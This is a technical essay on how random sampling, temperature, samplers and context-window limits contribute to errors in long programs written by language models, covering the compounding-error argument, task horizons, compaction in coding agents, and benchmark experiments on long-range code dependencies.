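# Random Sampling and Context-Window Limits as Sources of Error in Long Code Written by Language Models

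## How a language model writes a long program

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, including computer code. A user supplies some text, such as a request for a program, and the model writes what comes next in small pieces, usually picking each piece by a random draw. It can take only a limited amount of text into account at once. Either the random draws or this limit could plausibly cause errors in a long program. The three main views of what goes wrong are that small errors compound, that the limit on text matters most, and that errors do little harm as long as something catches and repairs them.

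### One token at a time

The pieces are tokens. A token is often a word or part of a word, and in code it can be a bracket, an operator or a run of spaces. At each step the model takes in the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, a rule picks one token, and that token joins the end of the text. The model then repeats the whole calculation on a text that is one token longer. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write the probability of a complete text as a product with one factor per token:

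P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given", so each factor is the probability of a token given everything before it.

Suppose a model has just written `for i in range(` in the programming language Python, and the plausible next tokens are `n`, `len` and `10`. If it samples `len`, an opening bracket becomes almost certain to follow, and the loop will run over the length of something. If it samples `10`, the loop will run ten times regardless of the data. This one token determines what the loop does, and all the later code has to work with that loop. The model also can't remove a token it has written. It can write a correction later, but the mistake remains part of the input for everything after it.

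### Temperature and samplers

The step from scores to probabilities has an adjustable setting, the temperature T. If z_i is the score of candidate i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all the candidates. Give `n`, `len` and `10` the scores 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so `n` gets 7.39 / 11.11, or about 67%. The same sum at other temperatures gives these rounded figures:

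| Candidate | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `n` | 2 | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| `len` | 1 | 12% | 24% | 31% |
| `10` | 0 | 2% | 9% | 19% |

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely token, and a high one spreads it out. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, so `n` is the most likely token at every setting, but a higher temperature makes it more common to draw a different one.

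Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token instead of drawing one at random. It is also called temperature 0, because the most likely token's probability approaches 100% as T approaches zero. Code needs little variety, which seems to favour greedy decoding. The early evidence against it came from prose. Using GPT-2, a small model by present standards, Holtzman and colleagues found that methods which search for the most probable text produced repetitive loops, while drawing from the full set of probabilities produced incoherent text. They blamed the incoherence on an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each very unlikely, which together have enough probability to be drawn occasionally. Samplers that exclude very unlikely tokens exist because of this tail. GPT-2's loops are weak evidence about current models writing code.

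A sampler is the rule that decides which candidate tokens can be drawn. Top-k, the simplest, keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least some fraction of the most likely token's. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) proposed min-p and suggests a fraction between 0.05 and 0.1. Under all three rules, the probabilities of the remaining tokens are then scaled up to total 100%.

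In the table's T = 1 column, top-p at 0.9 keeps `n` and `len`, which together reach 91%, and drops `10`. Min-p at 0.1 sets its threshold at 6.7% and keeps all three. Min-p is therefore the looser rule with these three candidates, but it is the stricter one with a full vocabulary and a high temperature. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, the model must supply the next word of a sentence explaining that a rainbow comes from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. At temperature 1 the model gives "light" 98.3%. At temperature 3 "light" falls to 34.4%, while "a" rises from 0.05% to 2.7%. Min-p now sets its threshold at a tenth of 34.4% and keeps only "light" and "sunlight". Top-p adds tokens until their combined probability reaches its threshold, so it also keeps "water", "moisture" and many others. After rescaling, "light" has an 81% chance under min-p and 38% under top-p.

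The effect depends on whether the temperature or the sampler is applied first. Most common software for running models applies the temperature first, according to Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, so the sampler works on probabilities that a high temperature has already flattened. They logged how many tokens top-p at 0.9 and min-p at 0.1 admitted at each step. At temperature 1, both rules usually left very few tokens to choose from, with medians of 2 for top-p and 1 for min-p. At temperature 2, the medians were about 90,000 and 14.

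Users of the strongest hosted models mostly cannot change these settings. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature and top-p settings whenever reasoning (the working-out a model writes before its answer) is on, and GPT-6 Astra's reasoning cannot be turned off. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 accepts only a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of at least 0.99, if they are set at all, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*. The familiar advice to set the temperature to 0 for code therefore applies only to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and to hosted models that still accept the setting.

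### The context window

The context window is the most text, in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes it as a "working memory", separate from what the model learned in training, and counts the model's response as part of it. Writing 50,000 tokens of a program therefore uses 50,000 tokens of the window.

Context windows are now large. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input and 128,000 output. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of a million tokens and an output limit of 128,000 for all four of its models. If a line of code takes about ten tokens, a single response can hold nearly 13,000 lines and the window around 100,000.

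The code has to share that space, though. *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026), by Earendil, the company behind the coding program Pi, describes what each request to the model contains. A request starts with standing instructions, descriptions of the tools the model may use, and files of project guidance. The whole history of the session follows: the user's messages, the model's replies, the commands it issued and their full output. Reasoning also counts towards the limit. The same code can take up space several times, once when the model writes it and again whenever the model reopens the file or a failing test prints part of it.

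A model with a context window of a million tokens can write a program longer than that, because the program is stored in files and the model can read some of them now and others later. The window limits how much of the program and its history can influence the choice of the next token.

### Agents, harnesses and compaction

Today a language model usually writes a long program as a coding agent, reading files, running commands and editing code over many steps, rather than in one response. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes each step of a run as follows. The model receives the context and generates a response, which may include a command. The computer executes the command and returns the result, which is added to the context for the next step. In the experiments of Roush and colleagues, a run took from tens to a few hundred commands and edits.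 Much of the text in such a run comes from outside the model. A compiler's error message, for example, is not randomly sampled, but it shapes the tokens that follow just as much as the model's own words do.

The program that runs this loop is the harness (some papers say "scaffold"). It controls what goes into the context, which tools the model has and when the run stops. The harness can have a very large effect on a model's score. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) notes that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of one set of programming tasks with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one. GPT-4 is an old model, and the gap may not be as large for new ones. Still, any score quoted for a model always measures the model and a harness together.

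Long sessions eventually fill the window. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the harness shortens or summarises the earlier work so that the session can continue. Pi's method is a typical example. It leaves roughly the last 20,000 tokens untouched, which Earendil puts at 5 to 20 turns, and asks a model to replace everything older with a structured summary that has sections for the goal, the progress so far and the key decisions. A detail that the summary omits no longer affects the code unless the model comes across it again in a file. The summary can also contain mistakes, since a model writes it.

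### Counting successes

Because runs differ, the result of one attempt at a task doesn't reliably predict the result of the next, so researchers use three measures of success. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do.

If an agent succeeds in seven of ten attempts at a task, its pass@1 is 70%. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten attempts. Only one of them consists of the three failures, so pass@3, the chance that at least one of three randomly picked attempts succeeded, is 119/120, or 99.2%. Thirty-five consist entirely of successes, so pass^3, the chance that all three succeeded, is 35/120, or 29.2%. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate these figures for each task and average them over all the tasks in a benchmark. Pass@3 is relevant only to somebody who can tell which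 of three attempts worked, while pass^3 is relevant to somebody who needs the job done correctly on three separate occasions.

Many experiments on coding agents use the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 real issues (bug reports and requests for changes) from 12 open-source Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code, but not the tests, and has to edit the code. Some tests fail on the original code and should pass after a correct fix. Others already pass and should still pass after the edit, which shows that it broke nothing else. The agent resolves the issue only if every test in both groups passes. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen tasks from an earlier, larger set and remove those with vague descriptions or unfair tests.

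The benchmark is poorly suited to studying long code because its tasks are short: the developers judged that 196 of the 500 would take an experienced engineer under 15 minutes, and only 45 more than an hour. The record of searching and testing usually grows long in these runs, while the final edit stays small. The benchmark's scores have also become less reliable. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), reviewers examined 138 tasks that one of the company's models had failed to solve consistently. They found serious flaws, mostly tests that reject correct solutions, in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, a sixth of the whole set. All the leading models that OpenAI probed could also reproduce details of some tasks or their published fixes, evidently from training. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI, a research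 group that runs its own evaluations, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

Despite these flaws, the benchmark can still help answer the questions here. When an experiment runs the same model on the same tasks with two samplers, the bad tests and remembered fixes are present in both runs, so a large difference in score is still evidence about the samplers. An absolute score is much weaker evidence of how well a model writes software.

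### Four things that people run together

People who complain about randomness in generated code tend to mix up variation in output, errors, contradictions within the code and unfinished code. These four problems have different causes and need different remedies.

Variation on its own is harmless. One run may write `range(n)` and another `range(len(items))`, and both are right if `n` is the number of items. Variation can also come from sources other than the random draw. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs differed even at temperature 0, which they attributed to details such as rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers group requests together.

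Wrong code fails to do what the task requires, and it can be wrong in the same way every time. If the model gives its highest score to `n` where the loop needs `n + 1`, greedy decoding will repeat the mistake on every run. Random sampling would sometimes choose `n + 1`.

Code is contradictory when its parts disagree. For example, a function near the start of a program returns a distance in metres, and a call 3,000 lines later treats the number as kilometres. Each part may look sensible on its own and pass its own tests. The contradiction alone does not show what caused it. Compaction may have removed the definition from the context window before the model wrote the call, but an unlucky random sample can produce the same error while the definition is still in the window.

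Unfinished code may be correct up to the point where it stops. According to Anthropic, recent Claude models stop when they reach the end of the context window and return a code that gives the reason, which a harness can easily detect. It is harder to detect when a model stops before reaching the limit. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, would end tasks too soon as its context limit approached, until engineers changed the harness to restart it with a cleared context. SWE-bench Verified records wrong, contradictory and half-finished patches all as unresolved, so telling them apart requires reading the runs.

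## The view that small errors compound until the code fails

Language models write programs one token at a time, and *Parsel* (Zelikman, Huang and colleagues, 2022) says that "each new token is a new chance to break the program". People who hold the compounding view think that this alone is enough to make long code fail, because the chance of an error at each token may be tiny, but the program works only if every token turns out well.

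### LeCun's argument

The best-known version comes from Yann LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a talk at MIT. LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who then also worked at Meta, pictures all possible texts as a tree that branches at every token. The correct answers form a smaller tree inside it. Let e be the probability that a token takes the text out of the smaller tree. An answer of n tokens is correct only if none of its tokens does this, so

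P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

Suppose one token in a thousand is wrong, so that e = 0.001. A function of 100 tokens then has a 90% chance of being correct. At 1,000 tokens, or about a hundred lines of code at ten tokens a line, the chance is 37%. At 10,000 tokens it is about 0.005%, or one program in 22,000. Other error rates give these figures:

| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
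|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | almost 0 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The same numbers recur along the diagonals because, for small e, the result depends almost entirely on e × n, the average number of errors in a text of length n. A model that is ten times more accurate can therefore write programs ten times longer with the same reliability. But as long as e stays above zero, a long enough program will almost certainly contain an error.

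LeCun concludes that models of this kind are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He proposes a system that would first plan its whole answer by searching for one that scores well on explicit objectives, and would use a language model only to turn the plan into text. In the same slides, he lists help with writing code among the things existing models do well. The two claims are compatible if "help" means short suggestions that a programmer reads before accepting, since (1 − e)ⁿ stays high when n is small.

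LeCun has kept the argument but has become more explicit about its conditions. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a talk at Harvard, repeated the formula unchanged. A year and a half later, LeCun (2025), in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, added the words "assuming independence of errors". He had already called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

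### How long a task can be

The same formula can give the longest task that a model will complete with a required probability. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this length the horizon. Write p for the chance that a step is correct, so that p = 1 − e, and s for the required chance of success. The horizon H is the number of steps at which the chance of a flawless run has fallen to s:

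p^H = s

H × ln(p) = ln(s)

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Both logarithms are negative, so H is positive. For example, if p = 0.999, ln(p) is about −0.0010005 and ln(0.5) is about −0.693, so the horizon at 50% success is 693 steps.

| Step accuracy | 50% success | 80% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

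The values in the 50% column are roughly 0.7 divided by the error rate. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, uses this shortcut to get half-lives of about 70 tokens at an error rate of 1% and 700 at 0.1%.

A step can be a token, an edit or a whole turn, and an accuracy figure for one doesn't apply to the others. If each token is correct with probability 0.999, an edit of 50 tokens is correct only 95% of the time. The horizon is then about 14 edits, or the same 693 tokens. Someone who mistook 99.9% for the accuracy per edit would expect the model to get 50 times further than it does.

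Sinha and colleagues draw an optimistic conclusion from the formula. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the horizon by ten, as the table shows, though a buyer who saw only a gain of less than one percentage point on a single-step test might decide that progress had stalled. Each halving of the error rate roughly doubles the horizon, so steady, barely visible gains in step accuracy can produce exponential growth in the length of task a model can finish. LeCun's pessimism rests on the same equation. The two views differ over whether developers can keep cutting the error rate faster than users lengthen the tasks.

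### Why precise work suffers most

If errors behave as LeCun supposes, any model's 50% horizon is about 69 times as long as its 99% horizon, because the ratio is ln(0.5)/ln(0.99), which does not depend on p. A model that completes half of its ten-hour tasks would complete 99% of tasks only if they took less than nine minutes. Its 80% horizon would be about a third as long as its 50% horizon.

This is why the compounding view is most worrying for precise technical work. Someone who wants a rough prototype can accept a 50% chance of success and try again, but someone who needs a correct numerical simulation and can't check its result independently needs a chance much closer to 100%. For a program of 10,000 tokens, or about a thousand lines, a 99% chance of having no errors requires an error rate of about one token in a million. Even an error rate of one in a thousand would produce an average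 of ten errors there.

Technical code also has more ways to be wrong than ordinary prose. One clumsy word doesn't ruin an essay, but a single wrong token can ruin a program, as the formula requires. For example, if a loop that adds up monthly figures runs over `range(11)` instead of `range(12)`, it leaves out December, and every total that depends on the loop is wrong. The program still runs normally and prints no warning.

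### What has to be true for the formula to hold

Miranda accepts the algebra but questions its assumptions that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that no error is recoverable. For code, it helps to split the last assumption in two: an error is fatal to the program if it stays there, and nothing repairs it afterwards.

Independence matters a little less than LeCun's wording suggests. If e is defined strictly, as the chance that the next token leaves the tree of correct answers when all the tokens so far have stayed inside it, then the probabilities of staying inside multiply exactly, whether or not errors are independent. The same rule gives the probability of a whole text. But nobody measures e directly. It is easier to count the wrong tokens in finished programs and divide by the length, and this rate can be very different from e. For example,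 programs of 1,000 tokens with an average of one wrong token each have an average error rate of 0.1%. If the errors fall independently, 37% of the programs are clean. If wrong tokens always come in bunches of ten, because one misunderstanding spoils a whole expression, there is only one bunch for every ten programs and about 90% are clean.

The error rate may also change over the course of a program. Many tokens in code are close to forced, such as the bracket that closes a call, and the risk is concentrated in the few that involve a real choice. Roush and colleagues' measurements at temperature 1 are consistent with this, since the samplers usually left only one or two candidates. Concentrated risk doesn't refute LeCun's argument, though. If a program twice as long contains twice as many real decisions, its chance of success still falls exponentially with length, only more slowly than a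 count of tokens would suggest. The decline levels off only if later decisions become safer than earlier ones, for instance because the finished part of the program shows how the rest should look. Miranda writes that dropping any of the conditions makes the decline less severe, but an error rate that rises with length would make it worse. Sinha and colleagues did find a rising rate in models that answered without reasoning first.

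Errors in code are fatal less often than the missing December suggests, because many different programs can correctly do the same task. LeCun's tree already includes all of these programs. But an experimenter who compares a model's output with a single reference solution will count harmless differences as errors and so greatly overestimate e.

It is also unclear what counts as leaving the tree. In Python, a second definition of a function replaces the first, so a model that has written a faulty function can still write a correct one further down. Strictly speaking, the faulty version never left the tree. But if the model writes two equals signs in a row with a space between them, Python will refuse to run the file whatever comes next. If e covers only unrecoverable mistakes like this, it is probably very small for a good model, and the formula allows very long programs. If e covers every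 mistake, it is larger, but many of those mistakes are not fatal, so the formula no longer applies. The argument is strongest for errors that a model could correct but never notices. How many there are depends on what checks the code, which is the main concern of those who think errors can be caught and repaired.

### An early test with chained operations

An OpenAI experiment seems to show the curve directly. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, a model trained to write Python. The researchers prepared 13 simple operations on a piece of text, such as converting it to lower case or removing every third character. They chained several together in a written description and asked the 12-billion-parameter version of Codex for a function that carried them all out. Each extra operation cut the pass rate by a factor of roughly two to three.

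Under the formula, the pass rate falls by a constant factor with each added operation. Five extra operations cut it to 1/32 of its starting value if the factor is two, and to 1/243 if it is three. The researchers remarked that people don't behave like this, because a programmer who can chain two operations should be able to chain any number.

The experiment is weaker evidence about random sampling. Each step is an operation that takes many tokens, and the description grows along with the program, so Codex may have misinterpreted the request rather than drawn an unlucky token. In another of OpenAI's examples, the request was to add 3 to one variable, subtract 4 from two others and return the product of all four. Codex left out one of the subtractions and returned the wrong product. Greedy decoding might well have made the same mistake every time.

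Zelikman and colleagues repeated the chained test with a later version of Codex and compared it with their own system, Parsel, in which the model writes each function separately and a program then tries out combinations. As the chains grew longer, recombining parts from two complete programs solved more problems than generating 16 complete programs. For example, suppose a program has ten parts and the model gets each one right half the time. A complete program is then right once in 1,024 attempts, so 16 attempts give a 1.6% chance of at least one success. With two versions of every part, the chance that at least one version is right is 75% per part, or 5.6% for all ten. The gain depends on having tests that can identify the working combination. The result also shows that a model may be able to write the parts correctly even if it has a low chance of writing a flawless program in one go.

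Codex is now of historical interest, and long chains of very simple operations no longer cause the best models to fail. Sinha and colleagues report that GPT-5, a model from 2025, carried out more than 2,100 steps of looking up numbers and adding them in a single response. However, *CodeEval* (2026) tested 15 models on 602 Python problems at three levels of complexity and found that scores fell consistently as complexity rose. The models had particular trouble with concurrency, where parts of a program run at the same time. A complex problem can have a short solution, so these results don't show whether failures multiply as code gets longer.

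### A theory in which the task matters

LeCun's formula applies to all tasks in the same way. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proposes a theory in which a model's limits depend on the task and are less severe for code than for most kinds of writing.

The theory begins with what the prompt leaves open. Majumdar measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The reliability ceiling of a task is

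R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the correct output Y before seeing the prompt X, and I(X; Y) is how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes. If the correct program depends on three separate yes-or-no choices and the prompt settles two of them, the ceiling is 2/3. No model, however large, can do better than guess the third choice, because processing a prompt cannot add information that the prompt lacks. The best possible model would therefore write the correct program half the time, so the ceiling is not a success rate.

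Majumdar splits the gap below 1 into two parts:

1 − R* = δ_r + δ_u

The resolvable part, δ_r, comes from missing information that somebody could supply, such as the rest of the codebase or the user's answer to a question. The subjective part, δ_u, comes from matters of taste that have no fixed answer. Extra context can close only the resolvable part of the gap. On this scheme, a poem has a permanent gap, while code with an ambiguous specification has a gap that context can close completely. If all programs that behave the same way count as the same output, code with a complete specification has no gap and its ceiling is 1.

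A model doesn't necessarily reach a ceiling of 1. Majumdar also asks how quickly the chance of an acceptable output falls as the model writes more. For code, the distance between an output and a correct program can be the number of failed tests. One proposition derives a minimum failure rate from the ceiling and the task's uncertainty, but when the prompt nearly determines the output, as with fully specified code, the minimum drops below zero and sets no limit.

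Another proposition is closer to LeCun's argument. It assumes that later text never brings the output nearer to a correct one, which again excludes repair. If every step has at least a fixed chance of producing a token bad enough to spoil the output by itself, the chance of success falls at least exponentially with length. Smaller errors speed up the fall because they leave less tolerance for later ones. Majumdar's main text and appendix give different exponents when these smaller errors are included, so only the shape of the curve is safe to use.

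How much harm the earlier errors do depends on how the tokens of the output are related. For each pair of positions, Majumdar considers how much one token reveals about the other when the prompt and all the remaining tokens are known. In a short-range task this is zero for tokens more than some fixed distance w apart, so a mistake can affect at most the next w positions. In a long-range task every position depends slightly on every other, and a mistake affects everything after it. Majumdar proves that, over a text of length L, errors of this kind reduce the chance of success by

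- at most a factor of exp(−c₁L) in a short-range task;
- at least a factor of about exp(−c₂L) in a long-range task.

Majumdar counts code as short-range and poetry as long-range, and takes the result as a formal account of why code stands up better to errors. The bounds don't establish this, because both are exponential in L and the constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the task. Unless c₁ is smaller than c₂, short-range code could deteriorate faster than long-range poetry. The bounds also don't exempt code from exponential decline. As Majumdar points out, though, a checker can test matching brackets and types without seeing the rest of the program, which is a reason to expect corrections made during writing to work better for code.

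### Whether a large repository fits the theory

The evidence that tokens in code depend mainly on nearby tokens comes from very short pieces of code. Majumdar took 500 samples from each of two collections of small Python problems and measured how strongly pairs of tokens were related within a span of 32 tokens, or about three lines. Such a measurement can't detect a link between a function and a call to it 3,000 lines away. Majumdar does mention that variable names, function calls and imports create scattered links over longer distances, and in a large repository (all of a project's files), the program depends on these links.

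One such link is enough to break the condition for a short-range task, which allows no dependence beyond the distance w. The long-range result doesn't apply either, because it requires every pair of positions to be related to some minimum degree, and most pairs of lines in a large project are unrelated. Neither bound therefore covers a repository, where the damage probably depends heavily on where an error falls. A wrong unit or data format at a point where many files meet can cause errors in all of them, while a slip inside a function that still returns the right values for almost every input may stay there for years.

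Large projects also rarely come with a complete specification. In OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified, for example, the most common serious flaw was a test that rejected correct solutions. When a test requires a detail that the issue never mentions, even a perfect model has to guess. In Majumdar's terms, the ceiling for that task is below 1 until somebody supplies the missing requirement. Often the missing information is already in the project, in a configuration file, a comment or the code that calls the function, but the model can use it only if that text is in its context when it writes the line that depends on it.

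## The view that the context window is the main limit

A model can't take account of code that is missing from its context unless it learned that code in training. People who regard the context window as the main limit therefore think most mistakes in long code come from missing or overlooked information rather than from unlucky random sampling. A line can be sensible given the text in the window and still be wrong because of a file outside it. If they are right, a file of 500 unrelated functions should be much easier to get right than a program of the same length whose parts all depend on each other, whereas the two should be about equally hard if the main problem is that small errors compound.

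Suppose a physics project contains a function `drag(speed, density)`, which computes air resistance, and thirty other files each call it once. A developer asks a coding agent to swap the two inputs, so that the function becomes `drag(density, speed)`. The agent has to change the definition and all thirty calls. Say it misses one, `drag(30, 1.2)`, which was written for a speed of 30 metres per second and an air density of 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre. Drag is proportional to density times the square of speed, so the result should be proportional to 1.2 × 30², or 1,080. The program now uses 30 × 1.2², or 43.2, so its result is 25 times too small. Python raises no error, because both inputs are still numbers.

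### Four ways to miss a call

The project may be too big for the context window. In *Can Language Models Replace Programmers for Coding?*, Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called REPOCOD from 11 popular Python projects, which average 290,110 lines in 2,610 files. At ten tokens a line, such a project takes up about 2.9 million tokens, nearly three times the size of a one-million-token window. The 31 files that matter for `drag` would fit easily, at about 34,000 tokens if they are of average size, but it is difficult to pick them out of 2,610.

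The agent may also have read the right files and then lost their contents from its context. For example, the window might fill up after the agent has corrected twelve calls, causing the harness to compact the session. If the summary records that the agent "updated `drag` and its callers" but does not list the remaining callers, nothing in the context identifies the other eighteen calls. A summary that omits the new order of the inputs could do more damage, because the agent may then write new calls in the old order.

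The model may also get the argument order wrong when both the new definition and the old call are in the window. The definition might be 200,000 tokens back, or the window might also contain a similar function, `drag_2d(speed, density)`, that kept the old order. Most of the experiments concern this case, because researchers can create it by adding text to a prompt.

Finally, the response may reach its output limit. If an agent rewrites thirty 500-line files in full in one response, it needs about 150,000 tokens, and a limit of 128,000 cuts it off in the 26th file. The last four files keep the old order. An agent that edits only the affected lines needs a few thousand tokens for the same job, so good harnesses rarely reach the limit this way.

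A model can also reach the limit on a job that should fit comfortably. In an experiment in Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), models copied sequences of up to 10,000 words, all identical except one. Every model copied less accurately as the sequence grew, and Claude models often kept repeating the common word until they reached their output limit. Qwen3-8B, a small model, stopped copying a 5,000-word sequence and wrote about needing a break and maybe going to the beach. Chroma ran this test at temperature 0, so random sampling doesn't explain the failures.

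### Windows and output limits in late 2026

The limits have grown a lot. Claude Opus 4.1, an older model that Anthropic still lists, has a window of 200,000 tokens and can write 32,000 in one response. The newest hosted models have about five times the window:

| Model | Context window (tokens) | Most output in one response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 200,000 | 32,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 | 128,000 |
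| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,050,000 | 128,000 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576, less input and reasoning |

GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November 2026 with the same limits as GPT-6 Astra, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. The figures for Google's Gemini 4 Argon come from 杨 (2026), *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*, on the Chinese news site DoNews. 杨 also reports that input, reasoning and output share one window. A session that has already used 900,000 tokens therefore has at most 148,576 left, not much more than the other two models can write.

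Price is another reason not to fill the window. According to TrustList, when a request to GPT-6.2 Astra exceeds 272,000 input tokens, the input rate doubles and the output rate rises by half for the whole request. The standard input rate is $8 per million tokens, so before discounts for repeated text, 272,000 input tokens cost about $2.18 and 300,000 cost $4.80. An agent may send a request like this at every step.

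The size of the window doesn't determine how well a model uses it. Google Cloud's *Long context* reports a retrieval accuracy of over 99% for Gemini's million-token window. That is very good for one lookup, but the change to `drag` could need thirty. If each lookup succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, all thirty succeed only 74% of the time. At 99.9% per lookup, the figure is 97%. A retrieval score also measures only whether the model can find a fact, while writing code usually requires the model to use it too.

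### Following a chain of calls

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues found that models had more trouble retrieving information from the middle of a prompt than from its beginning or end. Chroma tested models from 2025 on a simple retrieval task and found no notable effect of position. Working with code is harder than simple retrieval because the model may have to follow a chain of calls through several functions.

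*Evaluating Long Range Dependency Handling in Code Generation LLMs* (Assogba and Ren, 2024) tested this directly with a two-step task, in which one function returns a random string and a second function calls the first. The prompt ends with an unfinished line that checks the second function's result, and the model has to fill in the string. The function names are also random, so the model can't recall the answer from training. The researchers surrounded the two functions with irrelevant code, including up to five decoys of the same form, to make prompts of up to 8,000 tokens.

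The order of the two functions turned out to matter. With five decoys, GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, gave the right string in at least one of three attempts this often:

| Prompt length | Called function defined earlier | Called function defined later |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 99.8% | 98.3% |
| 4,000 tokens | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| 8,000 tokens | 96.2% | 83.9% |

The two columns contain the same information, yet the gap between them grows from 1.5 points to 12.3 as the prompt gets longer. Smaller models did far worse, with StarCoderBase-7B falling from 87.2% to 34.1% at 4,000 tokens. The effect was not universal, since in a three-step version at 8,000 tokens, GPT-4o scored higher when one called function came later (91.0%) than when every called function came first (85.2%).

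Assogba and Ren suggest a cause but don't know whether it is the right one. In models of this kind, the calculation for each token can use only the tokens before it. When the model processes a call, it cannot use a definition further down, and has to connect the two later. If this explanation is right, a harness that loads the thirty callers first and the new definition of `drag` last uses the worse order for no benefit.

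Two of the models, Mistral-7B and StarCoder2-7B, failed even the one-step task when the function was more than about 4,000 tokens away. Both use sliding-window attention, which saves computation by letting each token draw directly only on the most recent ones, here about 4,000. Information from further back has to pass through the tokens in between. When the researchers halved Mistral's window, the model began to fail at a shorter distance. Mistral's developers had reported a theoretical span of 131,000 tokens, so the length of text a model accepts can be much greater than the distance over which it can recall an exact string.

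Assogba and Ren added a comment above each function naming the functions it called and those that called it. Across all the models, the average score on the three-step task rose from 46.9% to 76.8%. Ordinary software can generate such comments, and they contain nothing that a careful reader couldn't work out from the code, so this improvement is the best evidence that the models had the information and failed to use it. The wrong answers fit the same explanation. About a fifth of them were the strings returned by decoys, and on average a wrong answer had almost no characters in common with the right one, whereas a model that got single tokens wrong would have produced answers close to the right ones.

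The models were from 2024 or earlier and had to answer immediately, as in code completion. A model that reasons first can follow a chain of calls one at a time. The random names also made the task unnatural, since real names hint at what belongs together.

### When length alone does the damage

A long prompt may also make a model perform worse even when it finds everything it needs. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) split short problems into the necessary facts and the question, and inserted irrelevant essays between them. They asked the model to recite the facts and the question word for word, and in a separate run to solve the problem. On multiple-choice problems lengthened to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, recited 970 of 1,000 perfectly, but its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2%.

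The essays could have been distracting, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. Accuracy still fell. They then masked the filler, so that the model worked from the same tokens as in the short version, but farther apart. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, a gap of 30,000 masked tokens lowered Llama's score from 57.3% to 7.3% and that of another small model, Mistral-7B, from 34.8% to 26.9%. The same number of spaces had lowered Llama's score by only 19.4 points. Masking is an unusual input, so it may have caused part of the larger drop. The researchers link the problem to training, which covers some positions in a long text better than others.

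Larger models' scores fell much less. With 30,000 spaces in the prompt, GPT-4o's HumanEval score fell from 68.3% to 65.2% and that of Google's Gemini 2.0 from 86.0% to 84.2%. Gemini lost 11 points with only 7,500 spaces, which suggests that some of the variation is due to chance. The results table also gives Claude identical figures for two different tasks, probably because of a copying error. Du and colleagues did not run the recitation test on the hosted models, so failed retrieval could still explain the small losses there, and only the results from the two small models support the claim that length alone reduces accuracy.

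Their remedy is to have the model first recite the relevant facts, then solve the problem in a new, short prompt that contains only the recitation and the question. On school mathematics problems with 26,250 tokens of essays inserted into the problems, this raised Mistral's score from 35.5% to 66.7%. For `drag`, the equivalent would be to look up the new signature and make each edit in a fresh session that contains little else.

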